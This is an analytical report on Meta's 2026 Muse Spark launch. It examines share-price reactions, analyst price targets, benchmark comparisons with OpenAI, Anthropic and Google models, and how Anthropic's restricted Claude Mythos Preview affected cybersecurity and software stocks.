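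If earnings forecasts stayed the same on 8 April, the whole rise in Meta's shares that day came from a higher multiple, which went from 16.6 to 17.6 times forecast 2027 earnings of $34.70 a share. The multiple was about as high on 26 October, when the shares stood at $635.44, according to FN2's *Meta Q1 2026* (2026). That was about 18 times the July forecast of $35.18 for 2027 earnings, the same multiple as in Post's note and still below the 20 at which the S&P 500 had traded in April.

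Investors did briefly pay more for Meta's shares, which reached about $778 in late September, or 22 times the same earnings. This was a little over two weeks after the company launched the Muse agent, its assistant for carrying out tasks. The shares then fell 18 percent in a month. An AI product could lift Meta's multiple above the market's April level, as Post had hoped, but the increase came with the agent rather than Muse Spark.

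### Better advertising and shopping

The most direct argument was that Muse Spark would help Meta earn more. Morningstar's *Meta* expected this to happen in two ways. Muse models could better analyse the data Meta collects about its users, which would improve ad targeting. Better AI features, including those for health questions, could also get people to open the apps more often and stay longer, so Meta could show them more ads.

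Morningstar also thought the model's efficiency would matter. Meta had disclosed that Muse Spark needed much less computing power than Llama 4 for similar performance. Meta shows so many ads that using a reasoning model to choose each one may be far too expensive, even if the same method is affordable for a chatbot. A more efficient model would lower that cost.

Mizuho was more interested in shopping, and thought greater use of Meta AI, especially its Shopping mode, could bring in significant revenue through search and better-targeted ads. Asking the assistant which running shoes to buy reveals much more about a person's intentions than scrolling past a photo of a runner. Piper Sandler also saw potential in Shopping mode and emphasised how many people Meta could offer it to, according to *Piper Sandler reiterates Meta stock rating on Muse Spark release*.

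A small improvement in advertising would have been enough to justify the abnormal return of 3.3 percent on launch day. At an unchanged multiple, Meta's profits would have to rise by the same 3.3 percent, or about $2.7 billion a year based on its 2025 operating profit of $83.3 billion. Ad revenue would have to rise by 1.4 percent to produce that profit if the extra advertising brought no extra costs, or by 3.4 percent at Meta's usual operating margin of 41 percent.

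It was hard to know whether Muse Spark would cause any such increase, because Meta's advertising business was already growing quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, the company showed 18 percent more ads than a year earlier and charged 6 percent more for each, according to South. Total revenue grew 33 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which ended eight days before the launch. Other AI systems were already choosing and ranking Meta's ads, so Muse Spark had to improve on them. Strong advertising revenue later in the year would not by itself show that it had done so.

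The analysts were cautious about how much Meta would gain financially from the model. *Mizuho reiterates Meta stock rating on Muse Spark AI rollout* reports that the bank wanted Meta to explain more clearly how it would turn its models into products beyond the Meta AI chatbot, which the bank considered important for justifying the scale of the investment. Morningstar called Muse Spark "a major win for Meta" but left its fair value estimate for Meta's stock at $850, which suggests it didn't expect the model to add much to future profits beyond its earlier forecasts.

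### How much the notes prove

Most analysts still rated Meta a buy after the launch. On 9 April, MarketBeat counted 42 buy ratings, eight holds and no sells. Even analysts with doubts have reasons to avoid a negative rating, because they need access to executives and their banks often want business from the companies they cover.

A simple test is to compare groups of past targets for Meta with the share price about a year later. FN2 lists individual targets with the share price at the time. The averages below count each firm once.

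| Targets published | Share price then | Range of targets | Average target | Share price about a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | $98 | $105–$168 | $144 | $284 |
| 30–31 October 2024 | $592 | $583–$705 | $656 | About $660 |
| 30 October 2025 | About $660 | $810–$1,117 | $880 | $635 |

The analysts were far too cautious in 2022, when even the highest of 19 targets was well below the price a year later. They were about right in 2024 and much too optimistic in 2025. Three sets of targets for one company are too few to show how accurate price targets are in general. But the average target was well above the current price every time, so predicting a rise did little to distinguish a good year from a bad one. The predicted rise was three times as large in 2025 as in 2024, but the shares fell.

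Analysts' price targets also tend to follow the share price. Wells Fargo had a target of $640 on 30 July, when the shares were at $586. The bank raised its target to $796 on 21 September, with the shares at $666, and to $1,000 on 6 October, with the shares at $742. The Muse agent came out during those ten weeks, so the bank had new information, but it is hard to believe that Meta's long-term value had increased by 56 percent. Less than three weeks after the last increase, the shares had fallen to $635.

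The April targets didn't last long either. Bank of America repeated its $885 target on the day of the launch and cut it to $820 twelve days later, although the shares had risen about 10 percent in the meantime, according to MT Newswires' *BofA Securities Cuts Price Target on Meta Platforms to $820 From $885* (2026). The Miami Herald's *UBS makes fresh call on Meta Platforms stock price* (2026) attributed the cut to concern about near-term advertising spending. JPMorgan had said in April that Meta's high spending should not put investors off, but it downgraded the shares on 30 April after the company raised its spending forecast. It upgraded them again in September.

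The average target across all firms was about $862 just after the launch, according to Parameter. It had fallen to $754 by 9 September, according to *Meta Stock Jumped 6.5% on the Muse Launch* (Estrada, 2026), and Google (2026) listed a similar average of $758 later that month. Between the first two dates, the shares rose from $612 to $654, so the gap between price and target shrank from $250 to $100. More than two-thirds of that change came from analysts lowering their targets, and the rest came from the rise in the share price.

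Even that modest rise came from a single day, 9 September, when Meta's shares gained 6.5 percent because of the Muse agent. They had closed the day before at about $614, almost exactly where they finished on the day Muse Spark came out. The April targets run until April 2027, so they could still prove right, but the shares would have to rise 36 percent in less than six months to get from the October price of $635 to the average target of $862.

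## Whether Meta had fallen too far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Rao (2026) reported in *Meta races to catch up to AI giants with new model*, published the morning after the launch, that analysts questioned whether Meta had already fallen too far behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Rao didn't identify them, and most of the brokerage notes from that week took the opposite view. Among the sceptics who were named, Williams made the clearest argument, twelve days after the launch.

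Later events mostly support the sceptics. Meta improved its models quickly, and for about eight weeks in September and October they seemed to have nearly caught up. Then Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose scores the press often quotes, replaced many of its tests, and Meta's models dropped well behind again.

### Three meanings of "behind"

A company can be behind in score, time or sales. Its score gap is the difference between its best model's score and that of the leader's best model on the same day. Its time lag is how long ago a rival first had a model as good as its newest one. Its sales gap is how much less AI it sells than its rivals to programmers and businesses, the customers who pay for AI directly.

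Meta improved quickly after the April launch but remained about as far behind the leading models. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). The April model scored 43 on the same version of the index. The eight-point gain brought Meta level with GPT-5.4, one of the leading models at the time of the April launch, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 now led with 60. Meta had gone from eight points behind GPT-5.4 to nine points behind Fable 5.

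Meta matched GPT-5.4's score but did not win the same customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis tried Muse Spark 1.1 before its release and decided not to move any of its own AI use to the model, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

### What the April tests measured

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests of Muse Spark after Meta gave it early access. *Muse Spark* (2026) reported a score of 52, which put the model fourth, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both at 57, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 53.

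Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, so Artificial Analysis concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in a single release. Part of the improvement came from Muse Spark reasoning before it answers, which Maverick did not do.

Meta was about two or three months behind in April. GPT-5.2 had led with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced that version of the index in January, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Opus 4.6, which scored one point higher than Muse Spark, had come out on 5 February. This was a good result for a company that had released no language model for a year.

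The individual tests varied more than the total suggests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 89.5% | 92.7% to 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from experts in many fields | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer questions about images and diagrams | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4% |
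| HealthBench Hard | Reply to difficult conversations about health | 42.8 | GPT-5.4 40.1 |
| GDPval-AA | Complete office tasks and hand in finished files | 1427 | GPT-5.4 1676, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1320 |

On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Muse Spark got only six to ten fewer right than its rivals. By September the test had become too easy to separate the best models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index.

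Muse Spark's best result was on HealthBench Hard, where *Life After Llama* reported that it led GPT-5.4. In HealthBench, an AI model grades each reply against a list of criteria, such as whether the reply tells the patient to seek urgent care. Meta had made a special effort with its health training data. That was a sensible choice for a company whose users ask everyday questions, but the result was weak evidence of the model's general ability.

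Muse Spark had a larger weakness on GDPval-AA. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' scores predicts how often a judge will prefer one model's work to the other's. Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4 by 249 points. By the usual Elo formula, a judge would prefer Muse Spark's work only about one time in five. Muse Spark would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro about two times in three, though, so Google was also well behind OpenAI on this benchmark.

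Muse Spark also trailed all three companies' models on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. These results matched Meta's admission that the model was weak at coding and long tasks.

How far behind Meta was therefore depended on how much such work counted. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index so that half the score came from three tests in which the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. Muse Spark's deficit against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grew from five points at launch to eight, while its deficit against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from five points to three.

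Muse Spark was more efficient, however. It produced 58 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to complete the April version of the index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Opus 4.6. A model that produces fewer tokens is usually cheaper to run, which matters to Meta because it offers its assistant for free.

### The sceptics' argument and the replies to it

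Meta was trying to catch up with rivals that were still advancing. Anthropic, which had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, released Claude Opus 4.7 eight days after the Muse Spark launch, according to release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research group. In July, Kan and colleagues wrote that the top of the field increasingly felt like a race between only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even so, they thought Meta had the best chance of joining them. They were unimpressed by Muse Spark, which did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone could download. But they expected a company that had rebuilt its whole team to be behind at first, and they cared more about how fast it was improving. They thought it very possible that Meta would overtake Google within six months.

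As evidence of rapid improvement, Meta had said in April that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If the same methods worked for larger models, Meta could make fast progress by using more of the capacity it was already buying. But Maverick was a weak, year-old model, and matching it with less computing power didn't prove that Meta could match the best current models. Meta's rivals had also had a year to make their training more efficient.

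Another doubt concerned the benchmark scores, which Williams suspected overstated how useful Muse Spark was in practice. The specially tuned versions of Llama 4 had given reason to be wary. A Meta executive denied at the time that the company had trained on the test questions (Fortune, 2026), but a company can also raise its scores without seeing the questions, by concentrating its training on the kinds of task that popular tests contain.

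The best reply in April was that Artificial Analysis had run the tests itself, which made it harder for Meta to choose which results to publish. But this didn't rule out that Meta had trained the model for the tests, and most outsiders couldn't repeat the measurements because Meta had not yet opened the model to developers. Williams also acknowledged that the first reviews were mostly positive, unlike those of Llama 4, but the evidence available in April could not settle the question.

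Williams's most original argument concerned post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers shape how a model behaves, including how resourceful it is and how it handles ethical questions. Williams thought Anthropic and OpenAI excelled at this and doubted that Zuckerberg could buy the same skill at any price. Meta's habit of managing by metrics might help it catch up, but would guide it poorly once it had no one left to copy.

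Kan and colleagues gave the strongest reason to disagree with Williams, although they weren't responding directly. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checking program or another model grades the result, and developers use the grade to improve the model. This requires a huge supply of realistic tasks. Leading AI companies will pay more than $5,000 for one good coding task, and Meta had assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks full-time. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, used the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time experts in the second quarter. Meta had also begun recording some employees' screens and keystrokes, which can show how people do office work.

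Money can therefore buy a large part of post-training. It is less clear that money can buy the part Williams valued most, because creativity and good sense are harder for a checker to judge than whether a program runs. SemiAnalysis's engineers noticed two flaws of the sort that good post-training is supposed to remove. Muse Spark 1.1 tended to ignore warnings in code instead of fixing their cause, and it used its editing tool incorrectly.

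The last doubt was commercial, because Muse Spark was weakest at coding and agentic work, which businesses pay for directly. Kan and colleagues judged AI companies largely by their abilities in these areas, and criticised Google for lacking a convincing coding product. The prices AI companies pay for coding tasks also suggest that they expect to earn a great deal from coding.

Almost all of Meta's revenue came from advertising, so it could benefit from a model that was good at health questions and photographs without selling anything to programmers. But it soon decided to compete for those customers. In July it began selling access to its models for the first time, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* described it as a new low-cost competitor. Meta later added Muse Code, a coding tool with paid subscriptions.

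### How the later models scored

Meta released new models quickly. The table compares its highest-scoring model with the best rival at each date. Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during the year, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | Best rival | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 57 | 5 |
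| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| 27 October | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 8 or more |

By September the optimists seemed to be right. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The version that scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' index was available only to Meta's partners, but the version on general sale scored 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out less than two months earlier. Meta's public version also cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among AI companies, well ahead of Google.

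Meta made its largest gains where the April model had been weakest. On a newer version of GDPval-AA, which sets human performance at 1000, Muse Spark scored 1144 and the partners' version of 1.3 scored 1754. By the Elo formula, the September model would win about 97 percent of comparisons with the April one. Claude Fable 5 had led that test in June with 1818. Williams was right that Meta's post-training was not yet good enough in April, but Meta improved it in this area within five months.

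Meta also nearly closed the gap in coding scores. Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index measures how well a model works inside a coding tool. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In September, Muse Spark 1.3 was roughly level with OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 67, three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

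Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. Meta trained them at Prometheus, its new data centre complex in Ohio. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it. GPT-6 Astra was three points behind.

### The change of tests in the autumn

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore can't have scored more than 50, which put it at least seven points behind GPT-6 Astra. Neither Meta nor OpenAI had released a better model in between to explain the reversal.

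Muse Spark 1.3 shows the effect more clearly because Artificial Analysis published its score on each version. The table compares the partners' version with GPT-6 Astra. The middle row comes from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3, and the 37 comes from its *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| Version of the index | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 62 | 61 | 1 ahead |
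| Version 4.3, later in September | 48 | 53 | 5 behind |
| Version 5, from 27 October | 37 | 57 | 20 behind |

Meta's model fell from slightly ahead of the same rival to far behind it in about eight weeks. This is the best evidence for Williams's suspicion that benchmark scores made Meta's models look better than they were. Artificial Analysis had added more tests with secret questions or answers, partly to stop companies gaming the index, and these made up 60 percent of version 5. If Meta had concentrated its training on well-known public tests, its scores would have fallen like this when the tests changed.

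But version 5 also tested different skills. It gave science a quarter of the total score, including long research tasks that a model carries out on a computer and physics problems that the best models had not yet solved reliably. GPT-6 Astra led both tests, so part of its new advantage probably reflects real strength in science. Artificial Analysis also removed SciCode, a test of scientific programming on which Muse Spark 1.1 had ranked third among all models in July.

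Results on individual tests give mixed evidence of whether Muse Wonder's abilities extend beyond familiar tests. The one test that Muse Wonder Full led, GDP.pdf, checks whether a model can answer questions about long professional documents. Its questions are public, so a model could have been trained on them. But Muse Wonder also scored 68 percent on AutomationBench-AA, a private test of routine office software tasks, where the leader scored 78 percent. A model trained only to do well on familiar tests would be unlikely to score that high.

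The gap between the leader and the best model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, also grew, from three points to twelve. Meta may have had the same weakness as other companies trying to catch up, which tend to copy the abilities that existing benchmarks reward. That would not be cheating, but it would mean that the September scores had overstated how close Meta was to the leader.

Meta had anticipated complaints about "benchmaxxing", slang for building a model to do well on benchmarks, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) discusses them. The company tested Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on others it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they had more time to reason. Given its score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full also did better on the untargeted ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted.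 Meta attributed this to Muse Wonder Full's larger base model.

This experiment addresses the right question, but it compares only two Meta models. Muse Wonder Full could handle unfamiliar tasks better than Muse Spark 1.3 and still handle them worse than Claude Opus 5.5. Meta also chose which tasks counted as unfamiliar. If the result is right, it implies that Muse Spark 1.3, which had supposedly reached the frontier, was less versatile than its score suggested.

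### Where Meta stood in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 points, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

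Meta's best model was therefore about 18 points behind OpenAI's, or at least 12 counting Muse Wonder Full, which only Muse Code subscribers could use. Both gaps are much larger than April's five points, but the newer tests also spread the models further apart. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates Muse Spark's score on the current index at 31, which means Meta gained 13 points in the six months between Muse Spark and Muse Wonder.

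At that pace, Meta would need eight or nine months to reach GPT-6.2 Astra's score. If Muse Wonder Full's score is 50, the highest it could be, the same calculation gives about four months. These estimates are rough because progress is rarely so steady, but neither is shorter than the two or three months that the April scores implied.

Kan and colleagues said in July that even if things went well, Meta would not match Anthropic or OpenAI until the end of the year, and with a month left it had not done so. Their more hopeful prediction about Google had come true by early September, when Meta was ahead, but Gemini 4 Argon matched or beat Muse Wonder Full in October, and Gemini 4 Carbon extended Google's lead in November.

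Meta had also lost its price advantage at the top of its range. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task in the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at $1.27 per task. Meta remained very competitive in small models. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 at about a third of the cost. A cheap model like this may suit a company with billions of users better than an expensive one that wins benchmarks, but releasing one isn't what people usually mean by catching up with the frontier.

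Meta had made less visible progress with business customers. In October, when Muse Wonder Full still appeared to be in second place, LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) described the new models as competitive on paper but said their pricing and Meta's lack of support for companies would hold them back. Businesses that build on a model need contracts, technical help and some confidence that the supplier will keep offering it. Meta had been selling access to its models for three months, whereas OpenAI had started in 2020.

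## Whether Claude Mythos Preview overshadowed the launch

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day before Meta released Muse Spark, and Williams later wrote that it had overshadowed Meta's launch. That could mean that Mythos Preview drew more attention, made Muse Spark look less advanced, or held back Meta's share price.

The published scores show that Muse Spark was further behind than a comparison with public models suggested. Mythos Preview probably also drew more attention from people who follow AI closely, though this is hard to measure. There is no sign that Mythos Preview hurt Meta's shares. The shares that fell were those of software and cybersecurity companies.

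### A model few people could use

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that proved unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because criminals could use such a model to break into software as well as companies to repair it, Anthropic kept it from general release. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme also called Project Glasswing.

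The programme had eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Meta was not among the named partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Muse Spark was free.

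The model's existence was already public before the April announcement. In March, Anthropic had accidentally made public a draft blog post about it, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Fortune reported that company documents called it "by far the most powerful AI model" Anthropic had developed. The April announcement added the test scores, the partners and the decision to restrict access.

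### The scores side by side

Meta and Anthropic published results on several of the same tests. Muse Spark's scores below come from VentureBeat and LLM Stats' *Claude Mythos Preview vs Muse Spark* (2026). Except for GPT-5.4's chart score, which VentureBeat took from Meta, the other scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview's abilities and risks.

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Spark | Best public rival | Mythos Preview |
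|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in software | 77.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder faults across more files | 52.4% | GPT-5.4, 57.7% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do technical jobs by typing commands | 59.0% | GPT-5.4, 75.1% | 82.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert questions | 42.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44.4% | 56.8% |
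| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with web search and code | 50.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 53.1% | 64.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about scientific charts | 86.4% | GPT-5.4, 82.8% | 86.1% |

The gap between Muse Spark and Mythos Preview was widest in coding. Muse Spark failed to solve about 113 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Mythos Preview failed to solve about 30.

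Muse Spark and Mythos Preview were probably about equal on charts. LLM Stats counts the chart test as a clear win for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.2 percent, but Anthropic got that score by letting the model use Python tools. Meta seems to have run the test without them. It reported 65.3 percent for Opus 4.6, which is much closer to Anthropic's own figure for that model without tools (61.5) than with them (78.9).

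Small differences in the table mean little, because the companies ran their tests differently. On Terminal-Bench, for example, OpenAI reported 75.1 percent for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic measured 68.3 percent for the same model under the standard limits. A different set-up can evidently change a score by about 7 points, but Muse Spark was 23 points behind Mythos Preview on that test.

Mythos Preview may also have seen some of the answers during training. Anthropic checked this for the SWE-bench tests by removing problems the model might have memorised. At Anthropic's reference setting, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation can't account for much of a gap of 16 or 25 points.

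### How far the frontier moved

Across the table's seven rows, Muse Spark was on average about 4 points behind the best public model and about 14 points behind Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat the best competing model in 17 of 18 published comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points in those 17.

At the time of the launch, The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* concluded that Meta had caught up on paper, but that the gap might persist because Anthropic had already set a higher standard and OpenAI was rumoured to be about to follow.

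Meta's own charts left out Mythos Preview. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the company compared Muse Spark with the leading public models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and with Grok 4.2 from Elon Musk's xAI. Omitting Mythos Preview was reasonable, since its scores were one day old and the public couldn't use it. But as a result, the launch material compared Muse Spark with models that were no longer the best in existence.

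Nobody could buy Mythos Preview in April, so it didn't take customers from Meta then, but it indicated what Anthropic would soon be selling. The company said in its announcement that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards. By 10 June it had released Claude Fable 5, which Thompson, author of the technology newsletter Stratechery, called "the public version of Mythos".

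It therefore took about two months for the full extent of Meta's lag to become public. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was nine points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, and Fortune reported that it also trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models on a coding leaderboard. Investors who looked only at public models in April would have underestimated how far behind Meta would be by summer.

The comparison is still a little unfair to Meta, because it sets a model Meta had released against one Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. Meta also had larger models in development in April, but it published no scores for them, so outsiders couldn't compare the two companies' unreleased work.

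The gap also mattered less for the uses Meta had in mind. Mythos Preview's largest leads were in coding, which few people do on WhatsApp. The two models were about equal at reading charts, and Anthropic's summary of results included no test of health, the area where Muse Spark did best.

### Which launch drew more attention

Williams, who writes about AI models for a living, judged that Mythos Preview overshadowed Muse Spark. Counts of news articles or web searches for each name that week would be a better test, and without them the evidence is anecdotal.

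Some of the coverage supports Williams. The Daily Upside, a financial newsletter, put Anthropic first in the headline of its report on both models, *Anthropic Curbs Rollout of AI Skeleton Key While Meta Regains Model Momentum*. Stratechery did the same a few days later. A company withholding its best model because it might help hackers is also a more striking story than a company catching up with its competitors. But VentureBeat covered Muse Spark at length without mentioning Mythos Preview.

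The unusually heavy trading in Meta's shares on 8 April suggests that investors were not ignoring the company, even if AI specialists, who are a different audience, were paying more attention to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether it held back Meta's shares

Mythos Preview could have weakened Meta's share price response in two ways. Investors might have valued Muse Spark less because a competitor had a much better model, or they might have been too distracted by Anthropic's news to work out what Muse Spark was worth.

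Investors who thought Mythos Preview made Meta less valuable could have sold before Muse Spark came out. Nolan's report on the Mythos Preview announcement is timestamped 2 pm in New York on 7 April, two hours before the market closed. Meta's shares closed up 0.4 percent that day, 18 cents below their high for the session. Other news could have been supporting the price, but nothing suggests that investors lowered their valuation of the company.

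Investors might have reacted to Claude Mythos Preview earlier, when the model leaked in late March. But Meta's shares were already falling sharply then because of the jury verdicts against the company, so a loss of 1 or 2 percent caused by the leak would be impossible to detect.

Distraction is harder to detect, and economists have studied it mainly through earnings announcements. In their 2009 paper *Driven to Distraction*, David Hirshleifer, Sonya Lim and Siew Hong Teoh found that share prices and trading volumes responded less to a company's earnings news when many other companies reported on the same day, and that more of the price change came later. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet found a similar pattern for announcements on Fridays, when investors may be paying less attention. The immediate price response was 15 percent smaller than on other weekdays, the delayed response was 70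 percent larger, and trading volume was 8 percent lower.

If Mythos Preview had distracted Meta's investors, one would expect light trading on 8 April, a small initial rise in the shares and a further rise over the following days. Trading was heavy that day, and the shares gained about 3 percent more than the market's rise would predict. They did keep rising, by 2.6 percent on 9 April and about 10 percent over the twelve days after the launch. That could be a delayed response to Muse Spark, but the CoreWeave deal and other news also came out then.

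The effect could also be real and still too small to see. Suppose Mythos Preview reduced the immediate response by 15 percent, as a Friday does. Without it, Meta's abnormal return of 3.3 percent would have been:

**3.3 ÷ 0.85 = 3.9 percent**

The difference of 0.6 percentage points is worth about $8 billion, but Meta's shares typically moved nearly five times as much in a day. The Iran ceasefire was also a much bigger story for investors than either model, so any distraction might have come from that news rather than Anthropic's. Measuring the effect would require comparing many model launches with and without competing news.

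Anthropic had no listed shares in April, so it had no share price that might have shown how much investors thought Mythos Preview was worth or whether they expected Anthropic to gain at Meta's expense. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, but both are so large, and have so many other businesses, that investors' views of one Anthropic model are hard to detect in their share prices.

### The shares that did react

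Mythos Preview moved cybersecurity shares several times, not always in the same direction. The first two rows below come from Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, the third from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, and the last from the broker XTB (2026).

| Date | Occasion | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | News of the leak | −7% | −6% |
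| 7 April | Both companies named as Anthropic's partners | +6.2% | Nearly +5% |
| 9 April | Renewed worries about AI | −7.5% | −3.9% |
| 10 April, during trading | Further selling | About −7% | About −7% |

Shares in other security companies also fell. After the leak, Nolan reported falls of 5 to 11 percent at seven firms. On 9 April, Zscaler lost 11.4 percent and SentinelOne 5.4 percent, although the broker BTIG had also downgraded Zscaler.

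Investors were weighing whether AI would hurt or help security companies. If a model can find flaws better than nearly any human expert, customers may need fewer traditional security products, but a security company with early access to the model could use it to improve its products. JPMorgan took the more hopeful view of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks on 8 April, according to The Daily Upside. The next day, CrowdStrike's shares fell further than those of SentinelOne, which was not a named partner, so being a partner gave no reliable protection.

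The selling may have been excessive. After the leak, the bank Berenberg pointed out that the reported abilities were not new in principle, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Claude could already help developers find and fix flaws while they were writing software, which is only one part of the security business. XTB doubted that an unprofitable, unlisted company could disrupt a dozen markets with a product that wasn't on public sale.

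The falls spread to software companies more broadly. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) reported that an index of large American software and services companies fell 2.6 percent on 9 April, taking its loss for the year to 25.5 percent. According to Reuters, optimism about the ceasefire had kept worries about AI disruption "on the sidelines" the day before. If that is right, the ceasefire news delayed the market's response to Anthropic's model rather than Meta's.

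Mythos Preview wasn't the only cause of the fall in software shares. *Software stocks selloff* (2026) also mentioned Meta's new model, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and the investor Michael Burry's comments about competition from Anthropic. Muse Spark may therefore have contributed slightly to the fall.

Meta's shares rose 2.6 percent on 9 April, while the software index fell by the same amount. This is probably the best evidence that worries about Mythos Preview did not extend to Meta. The companies whose shares fell sell software and security services, which customers might replace with AI. Meta gives its software away and sells advertising, so a model that was good at coding threatened its revenue much less.

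### The advantage of a model people could use

Meta may even have benefited from the contrast with Anthropic. Anyone in the United States could try Muse Spark on the day it came out, whereas only a few dozen organisations had access to Mythos Preview. The Daily Upside said Meta was positioning itself as a new front door to AI, and described Mythos Preview as a lock-pick that its makers were hiding.

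This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Someone choosing a chatbot on 8 April could still use Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which scored higher than Muse Spark overall. Meta could also release its model freely partly because it was less capable. Meta found in its safety tests that Muse Spark could not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, so Meta did not need restrictions like Anthropic's.

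Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* made a more interesting case for Meta. AI companies have a limited number of chips, and a chip serving one customer can't serve another. Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing models. Offering Mythos Preview to flat-rate subscribers would have worsened the shortage, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict the model as well as a security one.

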